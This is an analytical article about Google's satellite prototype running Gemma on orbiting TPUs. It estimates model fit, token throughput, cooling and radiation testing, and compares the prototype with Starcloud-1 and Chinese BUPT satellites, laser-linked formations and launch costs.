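Beals wrote on Friday 30 October that the first answer had arrived that week. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called it the "first complete response". "Complete" could mean that earlier attempts had produced only partial answers, or that the message had made the full trip up and back. Either way, a TPU had probably done some computing in orbit during the early machine-learning tests, before the haiku.

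The team then asked for space-themed limericks and reports on the state of the satellite's systems. Google mentioned these prompts in the same post, so they came within days of the haiku. The number of prompts and the total running time are not public.

On 5 November, Information Age's *Pings in space* (2026) reported that Google's engineers were monitoring the effects of radiation and heat, but it gave no measurements. Google doesn't appear to have published any by early December.

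Information Age also puts the satellite at an altitude of 800 kilometers, which is probably wrong. The same article reports dozens of TPUs on each satellite, but NPR reports that number as Google's plan for much later satellites. Transporter rockets usually release their satellites at 500 to 600 kilometers. Some small satellites can climb from there to 800 kilometers, which takes a change in speed of about 130 meters per second. But a dead satellite at that height would stay in orbit for a century or more, and American operators normally have to remove theirs within five years of a mission's end.

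### One question, step by step

The satellite can exchange messages only while it is in view of a ground station, which lasts at most about 10 minutes per pass. Google's team sent the prompt during one of these passes. Stanciuc, citing The Register, reports that the team asked for a haiku from the perspective of a TPU orbiting the Earth.

The satellite's radio and flight computer receive such a message first and would normally pass it to the host computer. According to Pichai's post, the TPU then booted up and ran the prompt. For this to happen, the host has to read Gemma's parameters from storage and copy them into the TPU's memory. It then splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and sends them to the chip. The TPU computes a score for every token that could come next, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is finished.

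The host can then save the answer until the radio can reach a ground station. The first answer came down as the satellite passed over Svalbard. It isn't clear which station had sent the prompt or how long the team waited for the answer. If that station was at 45 degrees north and the satellite was heading north, the satellite would have reached Svalbard about nine minutes later. If Svalbard had also sent the prompt, the answer could have come back during the same pass or one orbit later, after about 95 minutes.

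Nearly all of this delay comes from waiting for a station, starting the chip and loading the model. The radio signal takes at most about a hundredth of a second. The prototype therefore replies later rather than in real time, which is good enough for testing chips.

Google almost certainly loaded Gemma onto the satellite before launch, because sending it up by radio would have been slow. At one megabit per second, 8 gigabytes of parameters would take nearly 18 hours of contact, or more than 100 full passes. Many small satellites receive data much more slowly, because operators usually send them only short commands. Operators could replace the model during the mission, but this would be tedious, while sending a new prompt takes a fraction of a second.

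### Which Gemma fits on one chip

Gemma suits this test because its models are small. The largest language models need many chips working together, but the prototype can run only one TPU at a time. Gemma's parameters are also public, so outsiders as well as Google could compare the satellite's answers with those of a TPU on the ground, if Google published the exact version, prompts and settings.

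Google hasn't said which Gemma 4 model is on the satellite. The model has to fit in the chip's memory, and a Trillium, the TPU most likely to be on board, has 32 gigabytes. The table shows how much of that the parameters of four Gemma 4 models would take up. Storing each parameter in fewer bits saves space but makes the model slightly less accurate.

| Gemma 4 model | Parameters | At 16 bits each | At 8 bits each | At 4 bits each |
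|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | About 5 billion | 10 GB | 5 GB | 2.5 GB |
| E4B | About 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 26B | About 26 billion | 52 GB | 26 GB | 13 GB |
| 31B | About 31 billion | 62 GB | 31 GB | 15.5 GB |

The two smaller models fit comfortably at 16 bits. The 26B model fits at 8 bits, with about 6 gigabytes left for the text it is processing and other temporary data. The 31B model would almost fill the memory at 8 bits, so Google would probably have to store it at 4 bits. Any of the four could have written the haiku, and its quality doesn't indicate which one did.

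### How much text a run can produce

A language model that answers one question at a time spends most of its time reading its own parameters from memory. For every token it generates, the chip has to read all the parameters that the token depends on. This sets an upper limit on the speed:

R = B / W

Here R is the number of tokens per second, B is the rate at which the chip reads its memory, and W is the amount of data it must read per token. A Trillium reads about 1,600 gigabytes per second. For a model that uses about 4 billion parameters per token, at 16 bits each, the chip must read 8 gigabytes per token, so it can generate at most 200 tokens a second. That limits it to 240,000 tokens in a 20-minute run, or 180,000 in 15 minutes. The 31B model at 4 bits would reach about 100 tokens a second.

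Actual speeds are lower because the chip also has to do other work between reads. Google DeepMind's *How Satlyt is building local AI for space with Gemma* describes a separate project in which Satlyt, which is developing AI software for satellites, had Gemma diagnose software faults. Satlyt measured speeds of 23 to 25 tokens a second. At that speed, a 20-minute run would produce about 30,000 tokens.

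Even the higher estimate is a small load for a radio link. The 240,000 tokens, roughly 180,000 words of English, would take up about one megabyte at an average of four characters per token. A link of one megabit per second would send that in eight seconds. A single uncompressed 20-megapixel image, at 12 bits per pixel, takes up 30 megabytes. Planet builds its satellites to send down large numbers of images, so a radio like theirs would have far more capacity than Gemma's answers need.

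A TPU can also answer many questions at once, using each read of the parameters for all of them, which greatly increases the total output. If it produced 100 times as much text, one run would yield about 100 megabytes, which a link of 100 megabits per second could send in eight seconds.

The link could be too slow if Google wanted to check the calculations in detail. For each token it generates, Gemma scores roughly 260,000 possible tokens. At two bytes per score, a run of 240,000 tokens would produce about 125 gigabytes of scores. Sending them all would take nearly three hours of contact, even at 100 megabits per second. Instead, the satellite could compute a checksum, a short number that changes if any of the scores do, and Google could compare it with one from an identical TPU on the ground.

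### What the status prompts could show

The prompts about the satellite's systems are closer to practical use than the poems. In two of Satlyt's tests, engineers introduced faults into an image-processing program, and Gemma condensed the resulting error reports from about 1,320 bytes to fewer than 470. Google DeepMind presents this as a way to save radio capacity and help operators understand a fault sooner. Saving about 850 bytes hardly matters on a fast link, so the readable explanation is probably the greater benefit.

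A language model can't measure a temperature or a battery charge, so it can report one correctly only if the host puts the sensor reading into the prompt or lets the model look it up. Otherwise its answer may be a plausible but made-up number. The published accounts of the prototype's status reports don't include Gemma's answers or explain where the data came from. If Gemma did have access to real readings, Google could easily check its answers against the satellite's ordinary telemetry, which Google would have to trust more than the model.

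### Eleven months of tests

Google wants the mission to last a year. Beals announced the first answer four weeks after launch, which leaves about 11 months if the year counts from launch. The next tests will examine whether the TPUs compute stably and without data errors under heat and radiation, according to 문 (2026), in *구글 첫 우주데이터센터 AI가 보낸 시 한편…"아래로는 푸른 구슬*.

Google doesn't appear to have published a pass mark, such as a maximum error rate or a minimum number of working chips. The table suggests what good and bad results would look like.

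| Question | What Google can record | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the cooling work? | Chip and radiator temperatures during full-length runs | Similar runs reach similar temperatures all year | Runs have to get shorter, or the chip slows down |
| Are the answers correct? | Differences from the same calculation on the ground | A handful of errors at most | Far more errors than the beam tests predicted |
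| Do the computers keep running? | Crashes of the host and TPUs | Crashes are rare and a restart clears them | Crashes are frequent or survive a restart |
| Do the chips last? | How many of the four TPUs still work | All four work after a year | One or more stop for good |

Generating the haiku hardly tested the cooling. The poem has about 20 tokens, which a TPU could generate in a tenth of a second at 200 tokens a second. At 350 watts, the chip would produce 35 joules of heat in that time, compared with 420,000 joules in a 20-minute run. Starting the chip and loading the model would have added more heat, but only a long run at high power can show whether the heat pipes and radiators remove heat fast enough.

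Information Age reports that the satellite has pumped fluid loops as well as heat pipes. If so, the pumps' moving parts could wear out during the year. But Google's earlier preprint favored passive cooling, so the article may be describing a design Google is considering for later satellites.

A full year is useful for the cooling tests because sunlight in orbit varies with the seasons. It is about 7 percent stronger in early January, when the Earth is closest to the Sun, than in early July. A radiator could therefore run slightly warmer in January without having deteriorated. If Google repeats the run in the autumn of 2027, at the same point in the orbit and with the same starting temperature, most of this seasonal difference will disappear. A higher temperature would then suggest that the radiator's surface had darkened or that the contact between the chip and the heat pipe had worsened.

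To measure the effects of radiation, Google mainly needs a lot of running time, because the beam tests predict only about two silent errors in a year, even with a 20-minute run on every orbit.

The chips will get much less use than those in a data center, which may run for years. With one 20-minute run on each of about 15 orbits a day, the satellite could compute for around five hours daily, or some 1,700 hours over the remaining 11 months. If the four TPUs split that time evenly, each would run for about 18 days. With only one run a day, each would run for little more than a day in total. The mission can therefore reveal only faults that appear early in a chip's use.

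Four chips are also too few to measure a failure rate. Suppose each has a probability p of failing within a year, independently of the others. The chance that all four survive is

(1 − p)⁴

If each TPU had a 53 percent chance of failing within a year, all four would still survive the year about 5 percent of the time. So even if all four work at the end of the mission, Google can only rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a yearly failure rate higher than about 53 percent. A large system that nobody can repair would need a much lower rate, and testing for one would take many more chips or years.

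One failed TPU out of four would be just as hard to interpret. The cause could be a weakness in the design or a chance defect in one chip or solder joint, and the behavior of the other three TPUs might help the team tell which. A failure of the satellite bus would be more damaging to the experiment, since it could end the mission while the TPUs still worked.

### "A very expensive haiku"

Several journalists remarked on the gap between the effort and the result. The Register, in a story that Stanciuc cites, called the poem "a very expensive haiku", and Information Age joked that it was the most complex and expensive one ever written. Loupia (2026) asks in *Un satellite, une IA et un poème* what the experiment cost.

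Google and Planet haven't disclosed the cost. Launching a 200-kilogram satellite would cost about $1.4 million at SpaceX's starting price of $350,000 for 50 kilograms. However, the prototype's mass is unknown, and its development probably cost far more than its launch. The smallest Gemma models run on ordinary laptops, so there is no practical reason to use a satellite just to generate poems.

The poem was a convenient way for Google to test whether the whole system worked. Loupia also describes the three lines as a check that the chips work in orbit. Times of Oman quotes Pichai calling the answer a "'hello world' milestone". Programmers trying a new language or machine traditionally start by making it display the words "hello world". The message is trivial, but it appears only if every step needed to run a program works.

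The haiku also required the radio, flight computer, power supply, host, storage, TPU and the software connecting them to work. It is a rough check on the arithmetic too, because each token depends on billions of multiplications, and a badly damaged chip would probably have produced gibberish. The poem instead follows the traditional English haiku pattern of five, seven and five syllables, and its first line, "Blue marble below", makes sense for a satellite. A small numerical error could still have gone unnoticed.

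Outsiders have to take Google's word that the text came from the satellite, since the news reports all rely on the company's account. There is no particular reason to doubt it, because Planet and SpaceX were both involved in the mission and Google would risk a lot by inventing such a modest result.

The criticism is fairer when applied to what people conclude from the poem. Information Age reports that Google has confirmed the viability of large-scale AI data centers in space. One chip answering a few questions can't confirm that. A large system would have to be affordable and keep thousands of chips running for years. In the same article, Beals says people tend to assume there must be a reason the idea won't work. His team looked for one, and "it turns out that it is possible". The evidence for that so far is mostly calculations and ground tests, plus a short demonstration on the satellite.

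### A first for TPUs

Beals described the answer as "the first-ever AI response from a data center class TPU in orbit". This narrow claim is almost certainly true, because TPUs are Google's own chips and another company could hardly have flown a data-center version without Google's knowledge.

Some coverage broadened the claim. A Times of Oman headline wrongly calls the haiku the first successful AI response from space. The startup Starcloud launched an Nvidia H100 in November 2025 and used it to run one of Google's language models in orbit, months before the prototype flew.

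Google still needed its own test, because a TPU has different circuits from an Nvidia chip and may respond differently to radiation and heat. Information Age reports that Google expects TPUs to scale more easily and efficiently than conventional chips, but the haiku provides no evidence for that. Comparing efficiency would require Google to publish the model's size, speed and power draw, ideally for a run long enough to warm up the chip.

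## How it compares with other AI computers in orbit

The startup Starcloud put an Nvidia H100 in orbit 11 months before Google launched its prototype, on a satellite with about the same electrical power. Smaller satellites had been using AI on their own images for years. Google's prototype adds a different kind of chip, with four on one satellite, and a planned year of tests that Google can compare with its published beam results.

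### Two reasons to put AI in orbit

Most AI in orbit works on data that satellites have collected. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Space AI Infrastructure*, call this onboard AI and say it is needed because satellites collect images faster than they can send them to the ground. A high-resolution imaging satellite can collect 1 to 2 terabytes of images a day, but its radio sends 220 megabits a second, and only during short passes over ground stations. Sending everything would take 10 to 20 hours of contact a day. The satellite needs far less contact time if it picks out the useful images itself or sends only what it found in them.

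The European Space Agency's Φsat-1, launched in 2020, used a neural network to filter out cloudy images, according to Li and colleagues. Planet's Pelican satellites process images with Nvidia Jetson processors, small AI computers designed for machines such as robots and drones. Most Jetson modules draw about 7 to 60 watts, so even a 60-watt module gives off about a sixth as much heat as a TPU drawing 350 watts. Planet therefore already had experience with AI processors in orbit, but not with cooling one that gives off as much heat as a data-center chip.

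The second purpose is to answer questions from people on Earth. This saves no radio capacity, because the question starts on the ground and the answer has to return there. The reason to do it in orbit is solar power, and the service has to compete with data centers on the ground. Wang and colleagues expect it to need constellations, at first of communications satellites that also carry AI chips, and later of satellites that fly in formation as data centers.

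The prototype falls between the two. Requests for haiku and limericks are general queries, but the satellite runs one chip at a time and can send its answers only when in contact with a ground station, so it has far less capacity than a public service. Its status reports may have been a small example of the first purpose, if Gemma wrote them from real sensor readings.

### Starcloud-1

Starcloud-1 launched on a Falcon 9 on 2 November 2025. McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space* quotes Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, describing it as a roughly one-kilowatt satellite with five GPUs, the graphics processors that do most AI computing. The best known of the five is an Nvidia H100. Some reports mention only the H100, and Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU* calls the satellite a "single-GPU system".

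Starcloud's satellite weighs 60 kilograms, and one of its GPUs, an Nvidia A6000, failed during launch, according to The Next Web's *Starcloud raises $170M at a $1.1B valuation to build data centres*. At most four GPUs were working when it reached orbit. An A6000 draws up to 300 watts and an H100 up to 350 or 700, depending on the version. Those two alone could have used most of a kilowatt, so Starcloud probably can't run all its GPUs at full power at once, just as Google can't with its four TPUs.

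Reports differ on which Google model Starcloud's satellite ran. Starcloud writes on its website that the satellite became the first to run "a version of Gemini" in space in December 2025. Johnston used the same phrase in the McKinsey interview, and NPR repeated it in its report on the prototype. But the Starcloud page also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, congratulating the company on using "our highly efficient open source Gemma models". Data Center Frontier also names Gemma.

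The model on Starcloud's satellite was almost certainly Gemma, not Gemini. Google doesn't publish the parameters of its Gemini models, so Starcloud could hardly have loaded one onto a satellite. Google builds Gemma from the same research as Gemini, which probably explains the looser references to Gemini. Starcloud doesn't give the model's size or generation on its page.

Starcloud also used the satellite to train a model, which Google doesn't plan to do with the prototype. The model was nanoGPT, a small language model whose code the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published for teaching and experiments. The Next Web reports that Starcloud trained it on the complete works of Shakespeare. Starcloud hasn't said how long the training took, but it could have been very quick. The standard Shakespeare example that comes with the code has about 10 million parameters, and Karpathy says it trains in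 about three minutes on an Nvidia A100, an older chip than the H100. The smallest Gemma 4 model has about 500 times as many parameters.

By March 2026, Starcloud was using the satellite to analyze radar images from another company, Capella Space, which The Next Web calls the satellite's first commercial use. Starcloud-1 has therefore served both purposes. Johnston told McKinsey that in the near term the company will mostly sell computing to operators of other spacecraft, who pay much more for it than customers on the ground. He also said that calling Starcloud-1 a data center is "a stretch".

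### Cooling by melting

Starcloud hasn't published how long its runs last, but Johnston has explained why the satellite can't compute continuously. In *Greetings, Earthlings*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, he says the company submerged the GPUs, motherboard and power electronics in a material that stores heat by melting. Once all the material has melted, the chips heat up quickly.

Paraffin wax absorbs about 200 kilojoules per kilogram as it melts. If 10 of the satellite's 60 kilograms were wax, which is a guess, it could absorb roughly 2,000 kilojoules, or the heat from one kilowatt of computing for about 33 minutes. Starcloud would then have to wait for the wax to solidify. If one square meter of surface at 47 °C radiated the 305 watts estimated earlier, this would take nearly two hours. This pattern of a short run and a long wait resembles the prototype's.

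Starcloud-1 shows that storing heat can keep a data-center GPU within its limits for a while, whereas Google's prototype tests heat pipes and radiators, which a larger system would need to run continuously. Starcloud plans to pump liquid past the chips to a large unfolding radiator on its next satellite, Starcloud-2. Google's satellite reached orbit before Starcloud-2. In March 2026 Starcloud expected to launch Starcloud-2 in October, but by August it had delayed the launch to 2027, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Starcloud raises $250M to build AI data centers in orbit*.

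### What became of Starcloud-1

Starcloud-1 was still in orbit and transmitting a year after launch. Sonik's tracking page *STARCLOUD-1* lists data received from its radio on 7 November 2026. This shows that the satellite has power and a working transmitter, but it could transmit even if every GPU had failed. Orbital Radar's *STARCLOUD-1* estimates that the satellite will re-enter the atmosphere in about one to three years.

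Starcloud-1's orbit is about 500 kilometers high and tilted 45.4 degrees to the equator. A sun-synchronous orbit at that height needs a tilt of about 97 degrees, so Starcloud-1's orbit isn't sun-synchronous. The satellite can spend up to 36 minutes of each 95-minute orbit in shadow. Starcloud, like Google, wants to put its later satellites in dawn-dusk orbits. If Google's prototype is in a mid-morning orbit, as its launch time implies, neither company has yet tested its computers in the near-constant sunlight that their plans depend on.

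The best available evidence about the H100's health comes from Johnston, who told Sequoia Capital some months into the mission that the chip had not caused any problem requiring a restart. He named power delivery and solid-state drives as parts that may need more attention. The lack of restarts is encouraging but limited evidence. Google's beam tests imply only one TPU crash in more than 30 years of nonstop running, so a chip as sensitive as a TPU would be very unlikely to crash in its first months.

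The absence of restarts also doesn't rule out wrong answers. Johnston argues that most bit flips hardly matter to a language model, because it can write two different poems of equal quality from the same prompt. This is reasonable for small errors, but not for larger ones that can ruin an answer. The argument also applies less well to radar analysis, where results can be right or wrong.

Before launch, Starcloud tested its chips twice with protons and once with heavy ions. Google's published tests did not include heavy ions. When asked what had surprised the company in its testing, Johnston called the subject core intellectual property and gave no details. He says in ISS Tracker's *Starclouds path to 88,000 computing satellites* that Starcloud has "an enormous amount of telemetry" on its GPUs in orbit, but the company doesn't appear to have published it.

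### Two Chinese satellites with published measurements

The best-documented case is BUPT-1, a satellite with much smaller computers. It flies in a sun-synchronous orbit at about 490 kilometers and carries two Raspberry Pi boards, which are cheap hobby computers, and two Atlas 200 DK accelerators from Huawei. Li and colleagues recorded its power, battery charge and surface temperature every few seconds for about four months. They also kept a thermally matched copy on the ground so they could compare the same workload in both places.

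Besides causing the shutdowns already described, heat made the chip take about 10 percent longer to produce each answer on some models. The team saw no radiation errors in several months. They conclude that, for ordinary chips in low orbit, heat and energy become a problem before radiation does.

That conclusion may not apply to a TPU. At the silent error rate Memon and colleagues measured on their small accelerator, a similar chip in Google's planned orbit would have an error about once every five years, so it would probably have none in a few months. A TPU running nonstop would have about nine a year. The case study also doesn't describe a check for silent errors, which a system log would miss.

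The Chinese team also worked on finishing long tasks when heat shuts a computer down. Their software, Rover, regularly saves the state of a model that reads images and text, so the model can resume after a restart. One request finished after three periods of computing separated by two shutdowns. Rover completed most requests in orbit, while an ordinary system completed none. The prototype hardly needs to save its state when writing a haiku, because even a long answer fits within a 20-minute run, but doing so would matter if Google tried tasks that take hours.

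A second satellite, BUPT-2, tested software updates. Sending a complete image-analysis program at 200 kilobits a second would take 10.7 hours of radio contact, or about two weeks of passes. If a tenth of the code has changed, sending only the differences takes seconds. The satellite can undo a failed update in about 36 seconds without help from the ground. Google will probably need something similar, because experimental software that runs for a year is likely to need fixes.

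Computers on the International Space Station are a less useful comparison. Hewlett Packard Enterprise has tested ordinary high-performance computers there, but the station supplies their power and cooling, and astronauts can replace parts.

### The satellites side by side

| | Google's prototype | Starcloud-1 | BUPT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Four TPUs | Five Nvidia GPUs, including an H100 and an A6000 | Two Atlas 200 DK accelerators |
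| Power | Up to about 1,000 W | About 1,000 W | Not stated |
| Mass | Not disclosed | 60 kg | Not stated; volume about 12 liters |
| Models | Gemma 4 | Gemma; also trained nanoGPT | Qwen3-VL-2B, for images and text |
| Length of run | 15 to 20 minutes, one TPU at a time | Not disclosed; can't be continuous | About 9 hours with one accelerator, under 2 with both |
| Cooling | Heat pipes and radiators | Material that melts | Conduction to a shared aluminum surface |
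| Published temperatures | None by early December 2026 | None apparent | Surface and device temperatures |
| Reported faults | None by early December 2026 | One GPU lost at launch; no restarts due to the H100 | Two heat shutdowns; no radiation errors seen |

BUPT-1 ran for nine hours and the prototype for 20 minutes, but the difference mostly reflects how much power their chips draw. An Atlas 200 DK draws only about 20 watts, so in nine hours it produces about 650 kilojoules of heat, close to the 600 estimated earlier for a TPU and its host in 20 minutes.

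Starcloud-1 weighs about 60 kilograms per kilowatt of power, but without the prototype's mass there is nothing to compare that with.

Error rates are even harder to compare. Starcloud-1 never passes over the polar regions, where more cosmic rays get through, while the prototype crosses them on every orbit. The satellites also have different shielding, and their chips run for different lengths of time. A fair comparison would need the number of errors, the hours each chip was on, the radiation dose it received in those hours, and how the operator checked its answers. None of the three operators has published all of this.

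### What Google's satellite adds

Before October 2026, Starcloud had shown that a data-center chip can survive a launch, run a language model in orbit and train a very small one. The Chinese satellites had shown how heat and battery wear limit ordinary computers in space. The prototype's first result extended Starcloud's finding to a TPU.

Google's results are easier to interpret because its satellite has four TPUs that share a design, a launch and an orbit. If one starts to run hotter than the others, Google can check for a loose heat pipe or a faulty chip before blaming the design. Starcloud lost one of its five GPUs, which included at least two models, and it is hard to know whether the model, its mounting or a single bad part was at fault. One failure in five is statistically consistent with a failure rate anywhere from 0.5 to 72 percent.

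Starcloud-1 has already spent more than a year in orbit, so lasting that long is not new. Google's advantage is that it published its beam results beforehand, which gives outsiders a prediction to compare with any data from orbit. Starcloud may well have better data from orbit already, but it has published neither that data nor a prediction to compare it with.

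## What the prototype leaves untested: laser links, formation flight and cost

Google's larger plan depends on many satellites working together, which a single prototype can't test. The satellites would have to exchange data by laser about 100 times faster than today's satellites do, while flying a few hundred meters apart for years. Launch prices would also have to fall steeply. Google has tested the lasers in a laboratory and plans to test them in orbit in 2027, but it has only calculations for the formation and the launch prices.

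| Part of the system | Best evidence so far | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| TPUs in orbit | The prototype has answered simple prompts | Flight, one chip at a time |
| Laser links between satellites | 800 gigabits per second each way over a short path | Bench test |
| Formation of 81 satellites | Simulated orbits | Calculation |
| Laser link to the ground | A NASA mission reached 200 gigabits per second in 2023 | Flight, but not by Google |
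| Launch at $200 per kilogram | Past prices and a cost model of SpaceX's Starship rocket | Projection |
| Coping with broken chips | Spare chips on board | Proposal |

### Eighty-one satellites in one cluster

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues illustrate the plan with a cluster of 81 satellites at an average altitude of 650 kilometers. All stay within 1 kilometer of the central satellite, and the distance between neighbors varies from about 100 to 200 meters. If each satellite carried 48 TPUs, consistent with the "dozens" that NPR reported, the cluster would have nearly 3,900 chips. At 350 watts per chip, each satellite would need about 17 kilowatts for its TPUs alone, 17 times what the prototype's panels can supply.

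The 81-satellite cluster is only an example. The researchers chose a square grid mostly because it is simple to describe, and a cluster with twice the radius would hold about four times as many satellites at the same spacing. All 81 share one orbital plane, which sunlight strikes roughly at right angles in a dawn-dusk orbit, so the satellites don't shade one another.

The alternative to formation flight is one enormous structure. Starcloud wants to attach computing modules of about 40 megawatts each to a central spine, according to *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), Forethought's study of the economics of orbital data centers. Cables could then carry data between the modules, but robots or astronauts would have to assemble the station in orbit. Google's researchers prefer separate satellites that fit on a rocket, so lasers have to carry the data between them.

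### Why the lasers need short distances

The required link speed depends on the job. When several satellites train one model, they must combine their updates to its parameters, usually at every step, and training a large model takes many thousands of steps. For a model the size of Gemma's 31-billion-parameter version, one set of updates at 16 bits each is 62 gigabytes. Sending it takes 5 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, the top speed of today's commercial laser links, and about 0.05 seconds at 10 terabits (10,000 gigabits) per second.

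Answering questions requires much less data, but delay matters more. If a model is too big for one satellite, the satellites have to pass intermediate results to each other for every token. Wang and colleagues calculate that satellites spread around an orbit at 800 kilometers would be about 4,900 kilometers apart, and that crossing one gap would add at least 16.4 milliseconds per token. That delay alone would limit each user to about 60 tokens a second. Across a 2-kilometer cluster, the delay is 6.7 microseconds.

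Agüera y Arcas and colleagues aim for about 10 terabits per second on each link. They would send 24 wavelengths of infrared light through one telescope, each carrying 400 gigabits per second, for a total of 9.6 terabits per second. Data centers on Earth already use similar equipment with optical fiber, but this equipment needs far more light than an ordinary satellite link delivers.

Closeness solves this problem because a laser beam spreads as it travels. At twice the distance, the same light covers four times the area, and a telescope of a given size collects only a quarter as much:

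P ∝ 1/d²

Google's researchers calculate that a 5-watt beam from a 10-centimeter telescope spreads to a radius of at least 95 meters over 5,000 kilometers, and that a matching telescope would then collect about 1.6 microwatts. The 24 channels together need about 240 microwatts, or 150 times as much. Because received power falls with the square of the distance, the satellites have to be about 12 times closer, or some 400 kilometers apart. The researchers put the limit at about 300 kilometers, which leaves some margin.

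At a few hundred meters, the satellites could exchange even more data by running several beams side by side. A beam of radius a stays narrow over a distance of about

L = πa²/λ

where λ is the wavelength, here 1.55 micrometers. With a radius of 5 centimeters, L is about 5 kilometers. With 1.25 centimeters, it is about 320 meters, so at that range 16 small telescopes could replace the single 10-centimeter one. If each carried 9.6 terabits per second, the link would carry about 150. This may be why Beals wrote of "tens of terabits per second" in the 2025 blog post, while the preprint asks for about 10.

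Google's bench test reached 800 gigabits per second in each direction with one pair of off-the-shelf transceivers. That is a twelfth of the 9.6 terabits per second, or the capacity of two of the 24 channels. The result shows that such transceivers can work without a fiber between them, but the test did not expose them to the movement and temperature changes they would face on a satellite.

### How satellites on different orbits stay together

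Satellites in different orbits can stay together if each takes the same time to circle the Earth. That time depends on the orbit's average height. Suppose one satellite follows a circle and its neighbor follows a slightly oval path with the same average height. The neighbor speeds up as it dips lower and slows down as it climbs. Seen from the first satellite, it passes underneath moving forward, rises ahead, drifts back overhead and sinks behind, returning to where it started after about 98 minutes.

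For small differences, the neighbor's position is

height above = h cos θ

distance ahead = −2h sin θ

where θ runs from 0 to 360 degrees over one orbit and h is the greatest difference in height. The loop is always twice as long as it is high. If h is 100 meters, the satellites are 100 meters apart when one is directly above the other and 200 meters apart when they are level, which matches the spacing in Google's example. The 81 satellites follow loops of different sizes with different starting points. If the Earth were a perfect sphere and nothing else disturbed them, they would hold the pattern without using any fuel.

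In practice, even tiny errors in average height disrupt the formation. A satellite whose orbit is 1 meter too low finishes each lap slightly early and gains about 9.4 meters on its neighbors. After a day it is about 140 meters ahead, more than the smallest gap in the cluster. Correcting the error requires changing the satellite's speed by only about half a millimeter per second. It is harder to detect such small errors and correct them across 81 satellites without causing a collision.

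The largest disturbance comes from the Earth's equatorial bulge, which also keeps the orbit sun-synchronous. The bulge pulls slightly unevenly on the cluster and gradually deforms it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that changing the loops' proportions from 2:1 to 2:1.0037 reduces the drift to less than 3 meters per second per year for each kilometer from the center. To correct this drift, a satellite at the edge would need to change its velocity by less than 15 meters per second over five years, which a small thruster can do.

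Air resistance is less predictable, because the thin upper atmosphere expands when the Sun is active. If the air slowed every satellite equally, the cluster would sink without changing shape. But if it lowered one satellite by 10 centimeters more than its neighbor over a day, the lower one would end up about 7 meters ahead. The Moon's pull hardly matters, since it is almost the same across the cluster.

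These results come from simulations. The researchers aimed to calculate the orbits to the centimeter, but they warn that the real orbits may differ from the model by considerably more. They also propose using machine learning to plan the satellites' maneuvers, which would require an accurate position for every satellite and a good forecast of the forces on it.

Two German radar satellites, TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X, began flying in close formation in 2010, at times only a few hundred meters apart. In a cluster of 81, however, most satellites have eight close neighbors, and one that loses control could drift into another's path within a day. Google's researchers suggest that a sideways swing in each orbit could make satellites that drift forward or back less likely to collide.

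### What the 2027 pair can test

The pair's main new task is to share machine-learning work over a laser link. Google doesn't appear to have published a target for the link's speed or the distance between the satellites. Both affect how much the test would show. A link of 100 gigabits per second would only repeat what commercial satellites already do, while one of 800 gigabits per second would reproduce the bench result in orbit.

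The pair could also check the calculation behind the design, which predicts that beyond about 5 kilometers, doubling the distance cuts the received power to roughly a quarter. If the power fell further, poor pointing would be one likely cause. At 5 kilometers, the preprint's design requires the beam to stay within about 1 microradian of its target, or about 5 millimeters. Commercial terminals already point this accurately over much longer distances, according to the preprint. In the 81-satellite example, though, a telescope would also have to follow neighbors whose direction changes by up to about 1,000 microradians a second.

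A useful computing test would be to split one model between the satellites. The 26B version of Gemma at 16-bit precision is too big for the memory of one Trillium chip but would fit across two. Google could run half of the model on each satellite and measure how much the link slows the answers. Training a small model across the pair would be a harder test, because the satellites would have to exchange updates repeatedly and detect any that errors had corrupted.

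Two satellites can't show how a network would behave in a large cluster, where data might pass through several satellites and the others would have to route around one that failed. They also reveal little about how 81 satellites would fly close together. The pair will probably communicate with the ground by radio, which would leave laser links through turbulent air untested.

### How launch could fall to $200 a kilogram

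The launch price per kilogram depends on the rocket and on how much of it a customer uses. A rideshare like the prototype's starts at $7,000 per kilogram. Google's researchers use $3,600, based on a reusable Falcon 9. Forethought uses about $1,500, close to the price of a fully loaded Falcon Heavy, SpaceX's larger rocket.

Google's researchers project a price of $200 by the mid-2030s, partly from a learning curve, a pattern in which prices fall by a fixed percentage whenever total output doubles. From Falcon 1 to Falcon Heavy, they found that SpaceX's price per kilogram fell by about 20 percent for each doubling of the total mass it had launched:

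p = p₀ × 0.8^log₂(M/M₀)

Here p is the price after SpaceX has launched a total mass M. The starting values, p₀ of about $1,800 per kilogram and M₀ of about 400 tonnes, are from Falcon Heavy's introduction. To reach $200 per kilogram, the total mass launched would have to double nearly ten times, which means launching about 370,000 more tonnes. If each Starship carries 200 tonnes, that is about 1,800 flights, or 180 a year for ten years. With about 70 percent fewer flights, the price would still fall to about $300 per kilogram.

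The number of flights SpaceX would need to reach $200 depends heavily on the learning rate. The researchers report that reasonable choices of data give rates of roughly 18 to 24 percent. SpaceX would need about 500 flights at 24 percent and about 4,300 at 18 percent.

The curve also doesn't match recent prices. SpaceX's Starlink network has about 11,000 satellites in orbit, which together weigh at least 2,900 tonnes even if all of them are the lighter first version. The total mass launched has therefore doubled at least three times since Falcon Heavy's introduction. Under the curve, the price should already be about $920 per kilogram or less, but it is higher. Launching more mass doesn't lower the price by itself. SpaceX may have cut its own costs without passing on the savings, and the largest price drops in the past came with new rockets.

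The researchers' second method estimates what a Starship flight would cost SpaceX. They get about $460 per kilogram if SpaceX throws the rocket away, at most $60 if it uses each part ten times, and at most $15 with a hundred uses. Forethought's figures are similar at about $475, $93 and $19. Forethought also estimates that reusing only the lower stage ten times would bring the cost to $228 per kilogram, still above Google's threshold, so SpaceX would have to reuse the upper stage as well.

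These are SpaceX's costs, and Google would also pay for SpaceX's profit. At a 75 percent profit margin, the highest estimate Google's researchers cite, a cost of $60 would become a price of $240. SpaceX could launch its own computing satellites at cost, an advantage Google wouldn't have until a rival such as Blue Origin offered comparable rockets.

### Starship's record and SpaceX's plans

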